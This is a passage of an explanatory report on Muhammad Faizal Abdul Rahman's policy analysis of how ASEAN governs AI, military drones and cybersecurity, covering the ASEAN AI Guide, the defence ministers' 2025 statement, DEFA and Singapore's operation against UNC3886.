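# Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman on how ASEAN should govern AI and emerging technologies

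## Faizal's work and the ASEAN rules he writes about

Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman is a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school in Singapore. He writes about technology and security in Southeast Asia, mostly about what the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's intergovernmental organisation, could do about them. He treats artificial intelligence chiefly as a security matter, in armed forces and cyberspace, and as something the United States and China compete over. "Abdul Rahman" is a patronymic, and he is usually called Faizal for short.

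Faizal worked in government before he became a researcher. According to his RSIS profile, he spent many years in Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, which is responsible for the police, and in the National Security Coordination Secretariat, which coordinates security policy across ministries. He headed teams there working on intelligence analysis, international relations and national security. He also had a stint at the communications ministry, where he worked on the overlap between digital security and geopolitics.

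His early work at RSIS fits that background. In 2016 and 2017 he wrote about police robots, smart CCTV, the terrorist threat to Singapore and why AI would not displace police analysts. He then wrote about fake news and foreign interference. By 2020 he was writing about Huawei and 5G and, with Dymples Leong, about the effect on ASEAN of what they called US-China "technationalism". Since late 2022 he has written mostly about regional security. Six of the seven papers that RSIS lists under his name in its defence institute's series have ASEAN in the title.

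All of this is policy analysis. Faizal argues from official statements, recent events and other analysts' research rather than from his own experiments or surveys. When he writes that a measure would build trust between militaries, he is offering an experienced practitioner's judgement, which has some value, but he has not measured the effect. He tends to word his proposals tentatively. Muhammad Faizal (2025), in *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence*, suggested that defence officials "explore" whether generative AI could produce harder scenarios for tabletop exercises, and whether a chatbot would make the defence ministers' website easier to use. He did not estimate how much either would help.

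### How ASEAN makes decisions

ASEAN was founded in 1967 and now has 11 members, the newest being Timor-Leste. In his introductory note to *CSIS Special Edition Commentaries* (2024), which he edited with Dandy Rafitrandi and M. Waffaa Kharisma, Andrew Mantong writes that ASEAN was meant to keep great-power conflict away while post-colonial governments pursued development. The founders expected security to come partly from economic and social cooperation, and that belief still shapes how officials in the region talk about technology.

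ASEAN decides by consensus. Ten governments cannot bind the eleventh by majority vote, so members usually soften or postpone a proposal that one of them cannot accept. This largely explains why so much of ASEAN's output on AI consists of guides, declarations and joint statements, which record what governments intend without creating legal duties. Muhammad Faizal describes the model as "process-based", meaning that it works through meetings, dialogues and consultations. He notes that ASEAN is not a military alliance and that its soft power lies in setting agendas and convening meetings.

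ASEAN also divides its work among three "communities", or pillars: political-security, economic and socio-cultural. Defence ministers belong to the political-security pillar. They meet as the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM), and as the ADMM-Plus when joined by partners that include the United States, China and Russia. Digital ministers meet under the economic pillar, in the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN). Questions about AI in banks and in drones therefore reach ministers through different pillars, even where the underlying software is much the same. The division also causes trouble beyond AI. In the collection that Mantong and colleagues edited, Julia Tijaja and Albert Sanghoon Park argue that ASEAN needs better coordination across its pillars to monitor problems and give early warning of them.

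### The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

The main civilian text is the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the ASEAN Guide), which the digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. In it ASEAN sets out seven principles for AI systems:

- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
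- robustness and reliability

The principles are similar to those in other international documents and draw on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's ethics guidelines. The practical advice is more specific. To be transparent, for example, an online shop should tell customers that its recommendation algorithm uses their purchase history. If a hospital uses AI to predict cardiac arrest, its doctors should learn which factors, such as age or blood pressure, most influenced the prediction. If a model is too opaque for that, ASEAN suggests measures such as audit trails and tests of whether the system gives the same result twice.

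Most of the Guide addresses organisations that build AI systems ("developers") or use them ("deployers"). It covers their internal oversight, day-to-day operations and communication with the people affected. It also recommends that they assess the risk of each use and choose a level of human involvement to match. A human "in the loop" makes the decision with the system's advice, a human "over the loop" supervises and can step in, and the system acts alone when the human is "out of the loop". Six case studies show how organisations, including the Indonesian ride-hailing company Gojek and Singapore's education ministry, apply parts of this guidance.

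A shorter part of the Guide is for governments. ASEAN recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, raise public awareness and get businesses to adopt tools that put the Guide into practice. For the region, it recommends a working group on AI governance, a compendium of use cases and an adaptation of the Guide to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

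The Guide is voluntary and does not replace any national law. ASEAN does not penalize companies that ignore it, though they may still be breaking the law of the country where they operate. The Guide's influence depends on companies finding it useful and on governments borrowing from it when they write their own policies, which ASEAN encourages.

Military AI falls outside it, a gap that matters for Faizal's case for defence cooperation. The stated scope is "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", which can be read as either including or excluding dual-use systems (those with both civilian and military uses). It is therefore unclear whether a commercial drone that an army might also buy would be covered.

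The original guide covers "traditional" AI and leaves generative AI for later work, listing risks such as deepfakes, factual errors and the leaking of private data. In January 2025 the digital ministers issued an expanded, also non-binding, guide on generative AI, and the working group existed by February. ASEAN thus carried out at least two of the three regional recommendations within about a year, which is fast by its standards, although setting up a committee and publishing a second guide are easier steps.

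Later measures have also been voluntary. In October 2025 member states adopted a declaration creating an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which is voluntary according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. At their next meeting, in Hanoi, the digital ministers agreed on a declaration that included closer AI cooperation (Tan, 2026, *ASEAN's New AI and Data Frameworks Push Connectivity to Intelligence*).

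Some commentators think this is no longer enough. *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, calls for binding AI rules and describes AI regulation as a widening gap that ASEAN has yet to address. But a binding text would need the agreement of every member, including governments with little capacity to enforce it, so its requirements would probably be weak.

### The defence ministers' joint statement of February 2025

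On 26 February 2025, a year after the Guide, ASEAN's defence ministers met in Penang, Malaysia, and issued a joint statement on AI in the defence sector (ASEAN, 2025). They acknowledge that their armed forces are already incorporating AI into military applications, and they expect gains in precision and accuracy. They also warn of an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence on the technology and a lower threshold for conflict.

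The ministers then make four commitments:

- They will promote accountable and responsible use of AI, on the understanding that accountability "can never be transferred to machines", and in line with international humanitarian law.
- They will promote cooperation that narrows the gaps in AI capability between member states, for instance through training, joint research, technical assistance and transfers of technology on mutually agreed terms.
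- They will develop cooperation through existing bodies, including the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE), a Singapore-based centre for ASEAN's militaries.
- They will encourage the ADMM-Plus expert working groups, in which partner countries also sit, to bring AI into their work.

The accountability clause is the firmest of these. It rules out the defence that a machine made the decision, but it covers who answers for the use of force, not who controls it. The ministers recognise the need for safeguards for "human judgement and control over the use of force" only in the preamble, not among the commitments. The statement bans no weapon and defines no category of system that would require human approval. It also has no deadline, budget or procedure for checking what members have done. It sets a direction, and the substance depends on what the ministers' subordinate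 bodies do with it.

The ministers make one link to the civilian side: they welcome the ASEAN Guide, the working group on AI governance and a regional roadmap for responsible AI as developments that will strengthen AI governance in ASEAN. They do not extend the Guide's seven principles to military use, and the four commitments do not mention the Guide by name.

### What Faizal says about the Guide

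Faizal wrote his May 2025 paper in response to the Penang statement, and he mentions the ASEAN Guide in a single sentence. He writes that the digital ministers' meeting in 2024 "focused on norms-making, such as the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and ...", to guide public policies and the private sector in the region.

Muhammad Faizal cites the Guide as one of ASEAN's existing efforts to use emerging technology "from a functional perspective", alongside the science ministers' priorities in biotechnology, food science and sustainable energy. In these efforts, each group of ministers uses technology for its own line of work. He wants ASEAN to go further and explain how such efforts serve the organisation's unity, specifically a collective voice on international security, stronger institutional processes, and member states that are better prepared for crises. He reasons that governments will have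 a practical motive to stay united if ASEAN is useful to them, and that technology is one way for it to be useful.

It would be a stretch to call this a view on the Guide's merits. In the paper, he does not discuss the seven principles, ask whether companies follow them, or take a side on whether rules should be voluntary or binding. One can infer that he counts the Guide as an example of ASEAN successfully producing norms, but probably not much more.

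### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), by contrast, is a binding agreement meant to connect the member states' digital economies. It belongs to ASEAN's economic pillar, whose council launched the negotiations on 3 September 2023. ASEAN described the launch as part of the region's recovery from COVID-19. In *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace*, Muhammad Faizal (2026) wrote on 30 June 2026 that officials had concluded the talks in May and would have the agreement ready to sign at the ASEAN summit in November.

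Cepeda (2026) reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that member states signed DEFA in Manila on 14 November 2026, the day before the summit opened. It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, and it replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. It enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

DEFA's requirements on AI are less clear. Cepeda lists AI among the subjects on which the agreement sets common rules, along with digital trade, data flows, payments and cybersecurity. Other summaries suggest something looser. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, an explainer from before the signing, describes the AI element as "co-operation". Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, lists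 AI among the emerging technologies that members plan to use to encourage innovation. After the signing, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as possible priority projects, but not AI. Because a binding agreement can contain soft provisions on particular subjects, DEFA's legal status alone is weak evidence that ASEAN now has binding rules on AI, and the descriptions of its AI content suggest cooperation more than common rules.

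The economic forecasts around the agreement also deserve some caution, because they are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things. Nuval reports a projection that DEFA will lift the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030. Cepeda cites a report by Google, Temasek and Bain & Company that puts it at $368 billion in 2026 and above $1 trillion by 2035.

Faizal is interested in DEFA mainly for its effect on regional security, rather than for its AI provisions or growth forecasts. He argues that closer digital connections between member states make the region's cyberspace more important to its security, and that economic integration makes DEFA an anchor for regional peace and stability. This is a large role for a trade agreement, but it follows from ASEAN's founding idea that development brings security. It remains a hope, since DEFA has not yet taken effect.

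Gan acknowledged that ASEAN members differ widely in digital infrastructure, regulation and business readiness. Cepeda reports that under DEFA, countries that are ready can start an initiative and let others join later. Gan's example was a group of countries allowing data to flow across borders in certain sectors, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. This makes consensus less necessary when carrying out the agreement, although every signatory first had to accept the arrangement. Members' readiness for AI is also uneven, according to the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, a chapter in a review of the region's digital trade, so any cooperation on AI would start from similarly unequal positions.

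## His case for ASEAN cooperation on AI in defence

In May 2024, three months after the digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide, Faizal published *ASEAN Should Watch the China-US Cyber Competition More Closely* in The Diplomat. He noted that frameworks on responsible AI, including ASEAN's, exclude the military and cyber warfare. He made the point in passing, as one of four reasons for ASEAN to discuss cyber norms with the major powers, and did not yet propose anything to fill the gap. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the National University of Singapore made the same observation in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* (2025) and called on ASEAN to set clear guidelines.

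The defence ministers' joint statement of February 2025 filled part of the gap with general commitments. Faizal then published two short papers, one in May on why ASEAN should cooperate on military technology and one in August on what it could do about AI.

### Usefulness, relevance and unity

In the May paper, Muhammad Faizal starts from a worry about ASEAN more than about AI. He thinks competition between major powers is dividing the member states, and that new technology makes this worse. When one country adopts a new weapon for its own defence, its neighbours feel less secure. The resulting distrust hinders multilateral cooperation, as does the inequality between countries that lead in technology and countries that get it from them.

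Faizal's remedy is shared technology, which he argues can make ASEAN useful and so give its members a reason to stay united. He reasons that an institution stays relevant only while its members find it useful. He had presented the argument days earlier to the Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI), a group of military colleges and think tanks that advises the defence ministers. According to NADI's *Chairman's Report of the Track II Network* (2025), he also gave a more immediate reason there, saying that members needed cohesion to weather President Trump's tariffs and a looming US-China trade war.

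He names three "strategic areas" in which technology could support unity:

- The first is a collective voice on international security, which he thinks depends on a shared identity. Military officers could use digital platforms like ASEAN's online archive of cultural heritage to keep up personal ties between meetings.
- For ASEAN's institutional capacity, he proposes the AI-generated exercise scenarios and the website chatbot mentioned earlier.
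- To make member states better prepared for crises, militaries could use commercial drones to find survivors and deliver supplies after a disaster, and 3D printers to make critical items on the spot. Aerial and sea drones could also help them respond when an undersea cable or pipeline fails. Members could share information about such incidents on a common platform, much as they do about terrorism through an existing initiative called Our Eyes.

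The disaster and cable proposals are the most convincing. They meet needs that every coastal member has, require no agreement about China, and use technology that is already on sale. The idea that a heritage archive would help governments take a common position is much less convincing.

The step from usefulness to unity is also doubtful. A government can value ASEAN's help after a typhoon and still disagree with its neighbours about who owns a reef. At the same NADI meeting, Arielle Ann Nicole Lopez of the National Defense College of the Philippines argued instead that people question ASEAN's relevance because of its muted support for members that suffer coercion from outside. She asked the defence ministers to take a collective position on China's actions. If she is right, better disaster drones would not address the main complaint. Senior Colonel Vu Cao Dinh of Vietnam added that AI could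 itself strain unity, because members may struggle to agree on standards for it. Faizal's argument probably works best as the modest claim that shared projects give members one more reason to keep taking part.

### What AI changes for armed forces

In *AI in Defence*, published in August, Muhammad Faizal (2025) turns from the general argument to AI. He calls its adoption by militaries "unstoppable" and compares it to the arrival of aircraft in the early 1900s, which changed warfare but also gave armed forces a new way to deliver disaster relief. He therefore takes this adoption as given and asks what ASEAN should watch for and where AI might help.

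He sorts the effects into three dimensions. The first is organisational behaviour, or how militaries think and prepare. China, for example, uses the AI model DeepSeek for non-combat tasks and to simulate battles. The second is operations, and his examples are the use of drones in the Russia-Ukraine war and Singapore's decision to teach new soldiers to fly drones. The third is strategy. Advanced countries gain influence by exporting military AI and shaping the standards for its use. More precise weapons also affect deterrence by changing how an adversary weighs the risks of attacking.

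His main case study is the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On what he calls the cognitive front, disinformation, including AI-generated deepfake videos, spread widely on both sides. Faizal warns that during the fighting, false images could distort each side's view of the threat and lead to escalation, in the worst case between two nuclear powers. He adds that afterwards they prolong hostility and make relations harder to repair.

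The two countries also fought their first drone war. They used swarms and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, to overwhelm air defences and strike across the border. Faizal worries that such strikes are too easy to choose, even if a government sees them as the restrained option. If they cost little and put no pilot at risk, leaders may order them more often, and any one of them could set off a larger confrontation. Each side then suspects the other's motives and builds more drones for the next round of fighting.

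The example illustrates his mechanisms well, but it is weaker evidence about AI itself. A drone that a person steers by remote control also spares the pilot and makes a strike less politically risky, and people spread false war footage long before deepfakes. Faizal does not try to separate out what AI added. The fighting also stopped short of the nuclear crisis he mentions, so the case shows that the conditions for escalation were present but not that AI would have caused it. The comparison is still useful for Southeast Asia, because its maritime disputes also involve neighbours who might use a drone where they would hesitate to send a crewed ship or aircraft.

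From this he derives three risks for ASEAN to monitor. The first is loss of human control over AI in weapons or the digital domain, which could lead states to misread each other. The second is that safeguards will lag behind the technology, so that militaries use AI in ways that break international law or the principles of the ASEAN Charter. The third is poor security, because AI depends on data and digital infrastructure that an attacker can corrupt or disable.

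Faizal says little about how humans would lose control, but Gomez describes some ways it could happen. People who grow used to AI outside the military may trust its recommendations too readily, and policymakers with little technical knowledge may overestimate what a system can do. Armed forces that buy systems from several suppliers, without knowing how each was designed, may find that they interact unpredictably. This last problem seems especially likely in a region that imports much of its military technology.

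### Monitoring AI through existing bodies

Faizal wants the ADMM's existing bodies, such as ACICE and the Malaysian-led ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, to keep track of AI risks, and he does not ask for a new institution. He wants each country's point of contact to pass these bodies' reports to the relevant departments of its defence ministry. This is sensible advice from a former official, because a regional centre can produce good analysis for years without affecting policy if officials in national defence ministries don't read it.

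He also proposes two sets of talks between ASEAN's pillars. Defence officials would discuss risks and responsible use with the civilian Working Group on AI Governance, which sits under the economic pillar. Military cyber units would hold technical exchanges with the ASEAN Regional CERT, which represents civilian cybersecurity agencies. The first set of talks relates directly to the gap he noticed in 2024. Civilian officials have already worked out how to match human involvement to risk, and defence officials could borrow from that work. But a system that helps select targets raises different questions, which a working group on commercial AI may have no mandate to answer.

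Finally, he proposes that ASEAN's militaries try AI in non-combat work through the seven ADMM-Plus expert working groups, whose subjects include disaster relief, maritime security, military medicine and peacekeeping. The groups already run tabletop and field exercises, so members could add AI to an activity they have accepted.

### From a maritime exercise to rules for drones

The most concrete proposal in the August paper is a maritime security exercise. Participating navies would use AI to build a fuller picture of activity at sea and to predict vessels' intent from their behaviour. Sea drones would help the navies cover large areas. Faizal wants the exercise to explore the risks of these tools as well as the benefits.

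He does not give a scenario, but one might go like this. Several navies are looking for a smuggler in a busy strait. Their software compares each vessel's course and speed with normal traffic and flags unusual ones. A fishing boat has switched off its transponder and is circling near a maritime boundary. One navy's system rates it a probable smuggler, while another's rates it harmless. The first navy sends a sea drone for a closer look, and the drone crosses the boundary. The officers have to decide who should have told whom about the drone, and whether a person should have checked the rating before anyone acted on it.

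Such lessons would inform confidence-building measures. Faizal suggests that states could notify each other before deploying drones near maritime borders, and that the region could agree on a minimum level of human oversight. He also suggests stress-testing how useful drones are in coordinated sea patrols.

Advance notice looks the most achievable. ASEAN's defence ministers already endorse similar measures, including a code for unplanned encounters at sea, guidelines for encounters between military aircraft and a direct communications link. A notification is easy to send, and a neighbour who spots an unannounced drone knows that someone has broken the arrangement. But giving notice of activity "near maritime borders" depends on states agreeing where the borders are. In disputed waters, a government might refuse to notify a rival because notifying could look like asking permission.

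A minimum level of human oversight is harder to agree on and much harder to check. States would first have to settle whether the human oversees the drone's route, the identification of a vessel or the decision to fire. As a starting point, Captain James Ramon of the Philippine armed forces suggested extending the ASEAN Guide's principles of oversight, accountability and transparency to defence (NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) summarises his talk). Even with an agreed definition, a navy watching a foreign drone cannot tell whether a person approved its last move, so each state would have to rely on the others' assurances.

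### His own doubts

Faizal had raised a more basic problem in May, in an interview for Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions*. He said ASEAN members might include AI guidelines in their military modernisation, but it was uncertain whether they would accept restrictions that limited their strategic options in the South China Sea. China's claims there overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei.

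His examples show what ASEAN states would give up by limiting military AI and unmanned systems. Indonesia is developing drones with Turkey, which he said could strengthen its defences near the Natuna islands. The Vietnamese company Viettel is putting AI into radar and electronic warfare systems, which could be useful on the islets that Vietnam controls. For a country facing a much stronger navy, unmanned systems are among the few affordable ways to watch and defend distant waters. Such a country would want something substantial in return for limiting them, and a regional code that China had not joined would offer very little.

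He also said that rules and norms work better when the parties to a dispute trust each other. ASEAN and China have been negotiating a Code of Conduct for the South China Sea for more than two decades, and he took the delay as a reason for pessimism. This creates a circularity in his case, because confidence-building measures are supposed to produce trust, but states seem to need some trust before they will adopt them. The best reply is probably that some measures need less trust than others. Navies can use AI together in a disaster drill without trusting each other very much, so Faizal's preference for non-combat uses makes sense as a way to start where the least trust is needed. The risk is that cooperation never extends to the armed drones that worried him in the India-Pakistan case.

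His third doubt was that ASEAN's one-year chairmanship was too short for significant progress on AI in defence. He therefore urged Malaysia to work with the Philippines, the next chair, to keep the subject on the agenda. In the same article, Tang Siew Mun of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, agreed that expecting that much from one chairmanship would be unreasonable.

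### Voluntary steps or binding rules

Faizal proposes only voluntary measures, though he does not argue against binding rules in these papers and says that safeguards must keep up with the technology. Several of his counterparts want firmer commitments. When NADI met in Thailand in August 2025 to discuss AI in defence, Ruby Alamsyah of Indonesia's defence university recommended a binding regional code with ethical principles and operational limits. The Malaysian Institute of Defence and Security suggested common guidelines based on the ASEAN Guide in the short term, and binding policies later.

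Ngo Di Lan of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam had made the fullest argument for binding rules on military AI a year earlier, in Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide*. He proposed a treaty or code of conduct for high-risk uses, particularly weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. If such weapons spread, they could start or escalate a war that nobody intended, and he thinks ASEAN has little time to influence the rules. His position is strong because voluntary restraint is most likely to fail in a crisis, when it is most needed. Faizal's own writing offers some support. He wrote in The Diplomat that there is no way to ensure compliance with cyber norms, so it is unsurprising that countries are investing more in cyber capabilities. The same could easily happen with voluntary norms on drones.

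Supporters of a treaty can also answer the objection that ASEAN does not make binding rules. Kyle Dane Ballogan, in a Modern Diplomacy article mainly about civilian AI, cites the region's 2002 agreement on haze pollution. He adds that a law can phase in its obligations and provide technical help, so that less prepared members have time to comply. But the haze agreement is a mixed precedent, because Indonesia, the source of much of the smoke, did not ratify it until 2014.

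The first argument for a voluntary approach is that ASEAN's members differ widely. According to a Lowy Institute article, also about civilian AI, ASEAN's approach lets countries with little in common take part and gives the less advanced ones time to catch up before regulation burdens them. In defence, there is the further reason that a government can block a binding limit it fears but may still let its officers join an exercise, which may show which limits are workable. Ngo concedes that binding measures would be far harder to agree. However, according to the Lowy Institute article, members may drift towards different foreign models under soft rules, and the whole approach could become insignificant without follow-through.

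Faizal's approach looks more promising than a treaty for the next few years, mainly because a treaty would not solve the problem of verifying compliance. ASEAN has limited enforcement powers, and inspecting the software in another country's weapons is difficult even for states that trust each other. But the advocates of binding rules are right that exercises can go on indefinitely without producing a commitment. A sensible compromise would be to seek firm commitments on what outsiders can observe, such as drone notifications, and leave human oversight to guidelines for now.

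NADI largely endorsed both approaches. Its members recommended that the ministers develop a code of responsible military AI, but did not specify that it should be binding. They also adopted Faizal's proposal for exchanges between defence officials, the civilian working group and the ASEAN Regional CERT, and supported using AI in the expert working groups and in confidence-building measures. NADI's reports go to senior officials, which gave his ideas a formal path to the ministers.

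### What the defence ministers did next

The ministers met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025, and their partners joined them for the ADMM-Plus on 1 November. Before the meetings, Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, said they would adopt a joint statement on AI in defence, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). But the Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration (ASEAN, 2025) only "welcomes" the statement from February. It does not provide for a code for military AI, drone notification or talks with the civilian working group.

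Two other decisions came closer to what Faizal had suggested. The ministers adopted a roadmap for the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, with activities and milestones for improving members' cyber defences. They also adopted a paper, sponsored by Brunei, Singapore and Thailand, on the security of critical underwater infrastructure. It sets out guiding principles for defence cooperation and encourages future work to protect cables and pipelines, according to the Singapore defence ministry's release *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace* (2025). Neither decision is specifically about AI, and there is little reason to credit Faizal with the second, since he noted in May that the subject had already come up at a ministers' retreat.

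The region's army chiefs went a little further in November. In a joint statement that MINDEF (2025) released, they recognised that AI could make disaster relief more efficient, accurate and responsive. They agreed to strengthen cooperation through digital technologies and a combined field exercise in 2026, the first to bring together three of the ADMM-Plus expert working groups. This resembles Faizal's proposal to introduce AI through practical, non-combat activities, although the chiefs did not commit to using AI in the exercise.

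The Philippines then seemed ready to provide the continuity he had asked for. In December 2025 its defence department listed AI among the key areas for its year as chair, alongside maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping (The Star, *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members*, 2025). President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. also promised to highlight the responsible use of AI in ASEAN's work on peace and security.

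AI was much less prominent when the ministers met in Cebu in late October 2026. Angeles (2026), in *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus*, reports that they adopted two documents, one for the 50th anniversary of ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and one for the 20th anniversary of the ADMM. The Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro Jr., opened the ADMM-Plus with three priorities: international law, continued practical cooperation, and food and energy security. Under the second he mentioned maritime security, disaster resilience and underwater infrastructure, but not AI. Officials may still be working on AI at lower levels, but at the level of ministers Faizal's worry about one-year chairmanships looks justified.

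China sent its defence attaché in Manila to the Cebu meeting, which was another bad sign for confidence-building. According to Chinese state media, the attaché was the lowest-ranking representative China has sent to an ADMM-Plus meeting. Southeast Asian navies could still notify each other about drones without China, but that would leave out the most powerful claimant in the South China Sea.

Civilian cooperation has meanwhile moved towards one of Faizal's preferred uses of AI. On 17 November 2026, India and ASEAN committed to responsible AI in disaster management, including early warning and coordinating responses, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). Singapore will take over the defence ministers' agenda when it chairs their meetings in 2027, and will also have to shape a defence cooperation framework that the United States proposed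 in Cebu. In *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*, Cepeda (2026) reported that analysts expected the framework to focus on maritime security, training and capacity-building. An exercise of the kind Faizal described would fit under any of those headings, but Singapore has not announced one.

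## Unequal national capacities and what regional action can add

Southeast Asian governments differ greatly in how well they can use AI and defend against attackers who use it. Faizal treats national defences, where most of the work happens, as the base and regional action as a complement. He argues that regional bodies should help narrow the gaps because a poorly defended member exposes the others.

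He makes this argument about cybersecurity, including threats that use AI. Extending it to AI governance in general, such as rules for hospitals or banks, is an inference.

### How the argument developed

When ACICE, the ASEAN militaries' cyber centre, opened in July 2023, Muhammad Faizal's *ASEAN Moves to Strengthen Digital Defence Cooperation* (2023) divided the digital domain into three overlapping parts. Hardware defence protects equipment such as routers, servers and the landing stations of submarine cables. Software defence protects code and data. Cognitive defence deals with what people see and exchange online, where disinformation can influence their thinking and weaken national cohesion. He offered this scheme because countries disagree about what the digital domain includes, and he called that disagreement a fundamental obstacle to cooperation.

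At the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, attackers used a Ukrainian news website to post a deepfake of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (Ang and Muhammad Faizal, 2024) cites this case and a fake recording from May 2024 in which President Marcos seemed to order the Philippine military to respond to Chinese attacks. Muhammad Faizal and Benjamin Ang, who heads the national security centre at RSIS, concluded that small states need help, as Ukraine did from the United States and from companies such as Microsoft. They also raised the idea of non-aggression pacts for cyberspace, but doubted that Southeast Asia could achieve them because ASEAN is not an alliance.

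Their next commentary, *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations* (Ang and Muhammad Faizal, 2024), appeared in September 2024, after OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write divisive articles about the US election and were probably linked to Iran. Ang and Muhammad Faizal compared generative AI to commercial drones because both give weaker actors a capability that once belonged to stronger ones. They urged ASEAN states to share information about influence operations, and digitally advanced states to train those with fewer resources. They argued that the advanced states would also benefit because their partners would become more resilient.

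### Advanced Persistent Defence

In June 2026 Faizal gave the argument a name, Advanced Persistent Defence. It is a play on "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled intruder, often backed by a state, who stays inside a network for a long time. Muhammad Faizal describes three activities that defenders should carry on continuously:

- They collect and share intelligence to assess threats.
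- They search their own systems for intruders, without waiting for an alarm.
- They respond to attacks and limit the damage.

Within each country, he wants civilian and military defenders to coordinate this work and to develop talent with universities and industry. For the region, he cites the adage that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and adds that threats could become "contagious" as members connect their economies under DEFA. He also warns that frontier AI models, the most capable ones, could create malware and speed up attacks. He does not develop the point, but faster attacks would make a monthly threat bulletin less useful.

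The adage fits online scams well, but it fits some other threats less well. Muhammad Faizal (2024) points out in *How ASEAN's Cybersecurity Push Could Protect People and Economies* that crime syndicates thrive in countries with limited cybersecurity and policing. Their victims live across the region. Manantan (2026), in *Fostering Cyber Accountability in Southeast Asia*, cites a UN estimate that such networks took $18 billion to $37 billion from victims in Southeast and East Asia in 2023. But the ransomware attack that disrupted more than 200 Indonesian government agencies in 2024 did its main damage inside Indonesia. Threats can also come from strong members. Faizal praises Singapore for arresting members of a hacking syndicate in 2024, but that syndicate had stolen confidential communications from foreign governments.

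### Two centres and three steps

Countries in the region cooperate through two centres, both in Singapore. The ASEAN Regional CERT is civilian and comes under the digital ministers. Its physical facility opened in October 2024, and Singapore is paying its costs of $10.1 million over ten years, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024). Its eight functions include helping national response teams share information, maintaining a network of expert contacts and running exercises.

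ACICE, the military counterpart, launched a Malware Information Sharing Platform in February 2023, according to MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE)* (2023). A country that finds malicious software can post the details so that others can check their own networks. ACICE also runs a Telegram channel, ACICE Chat. Militaries share only unclassified information on both.

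Faizal's concern is that civilian and military defenders often face the same threats but work in parallel, because they lack trust and use different concepts. He proposes three steps:

1. The ASEAN Cybersecurity Coordinating Committee would explore the link he had proposed in 2025 between the Regional CERT and military cyber teams. Both sides would keep their mandates, and the militaries would adapt lessons from the CERT's exercises.
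2. Militaries would use ASEAN's checklist for the UN cyber norms to review their policies, operations and diplomacy, with ACICE's help. The norms would give civilian and military defenders a common framework.
3. Militaries would build ACICE's malware platform, chat channel and contact points into their responses to cross-border attacks.

For the first step, the coordinating committee would need the defence ministers' agreement before it could arrange anything with their response teams, because it reports to the digital ministers. ASEAN's cybersecurity strategy for 2026–2030 (ASEAN, 2026) describes the committee as consisting of a working group on cybercrime and another on information and media, and names no defence body. The civilian and defence sides are not completely separate, however, since ASEAN counted ACICE among the initiatives in its previous civilian strategy. The second step has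 already begun, with a first workshop on cyber norms for ASEAN militaries held by ACICE and the UN's disarmament research institute in April 2026.

### Singapore's operation against UNC3886

Faizal's main example of Advanced Persistent Defence at the national level is Operation Cyber Guardian, Singapore's response to the intruder UNC3886. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, describes the group as linked to China. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's official account, *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026), does not name a country.

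The group attacked all four of Singapore's major telecoms operators. In one case it got past a firewall with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that has no available fix. In another it used rootkits, software that hides an intruder's presence. The operators detected the activity and told the authorities, who launched the operation in March 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated* (2026).

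More than 100 specialists from six agencies worked on the operation against UNC3886 over eleven months. The agencies included the armed forces' Digital and Intelligence Service and a technology centre in the defence ministry. Civilian and military teams studied the networks and hunted for the intruders. Defenders then closed the access points and expanded monitoring. UNC3886 stole a small amount of technical data and gained limited access to critical systems, but the agency found no evidence that it had taken customer records or disrupted services. This is the government's assessment of its own operation, though it warns that the group may try to return.

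The operation stayed within one country. To illustrate what Faizal's three steps might add, suppose UNC3886 had also used the same firewall flaw against an operator in a neighbouring country, and that country's armed forces relied on the operator's network.

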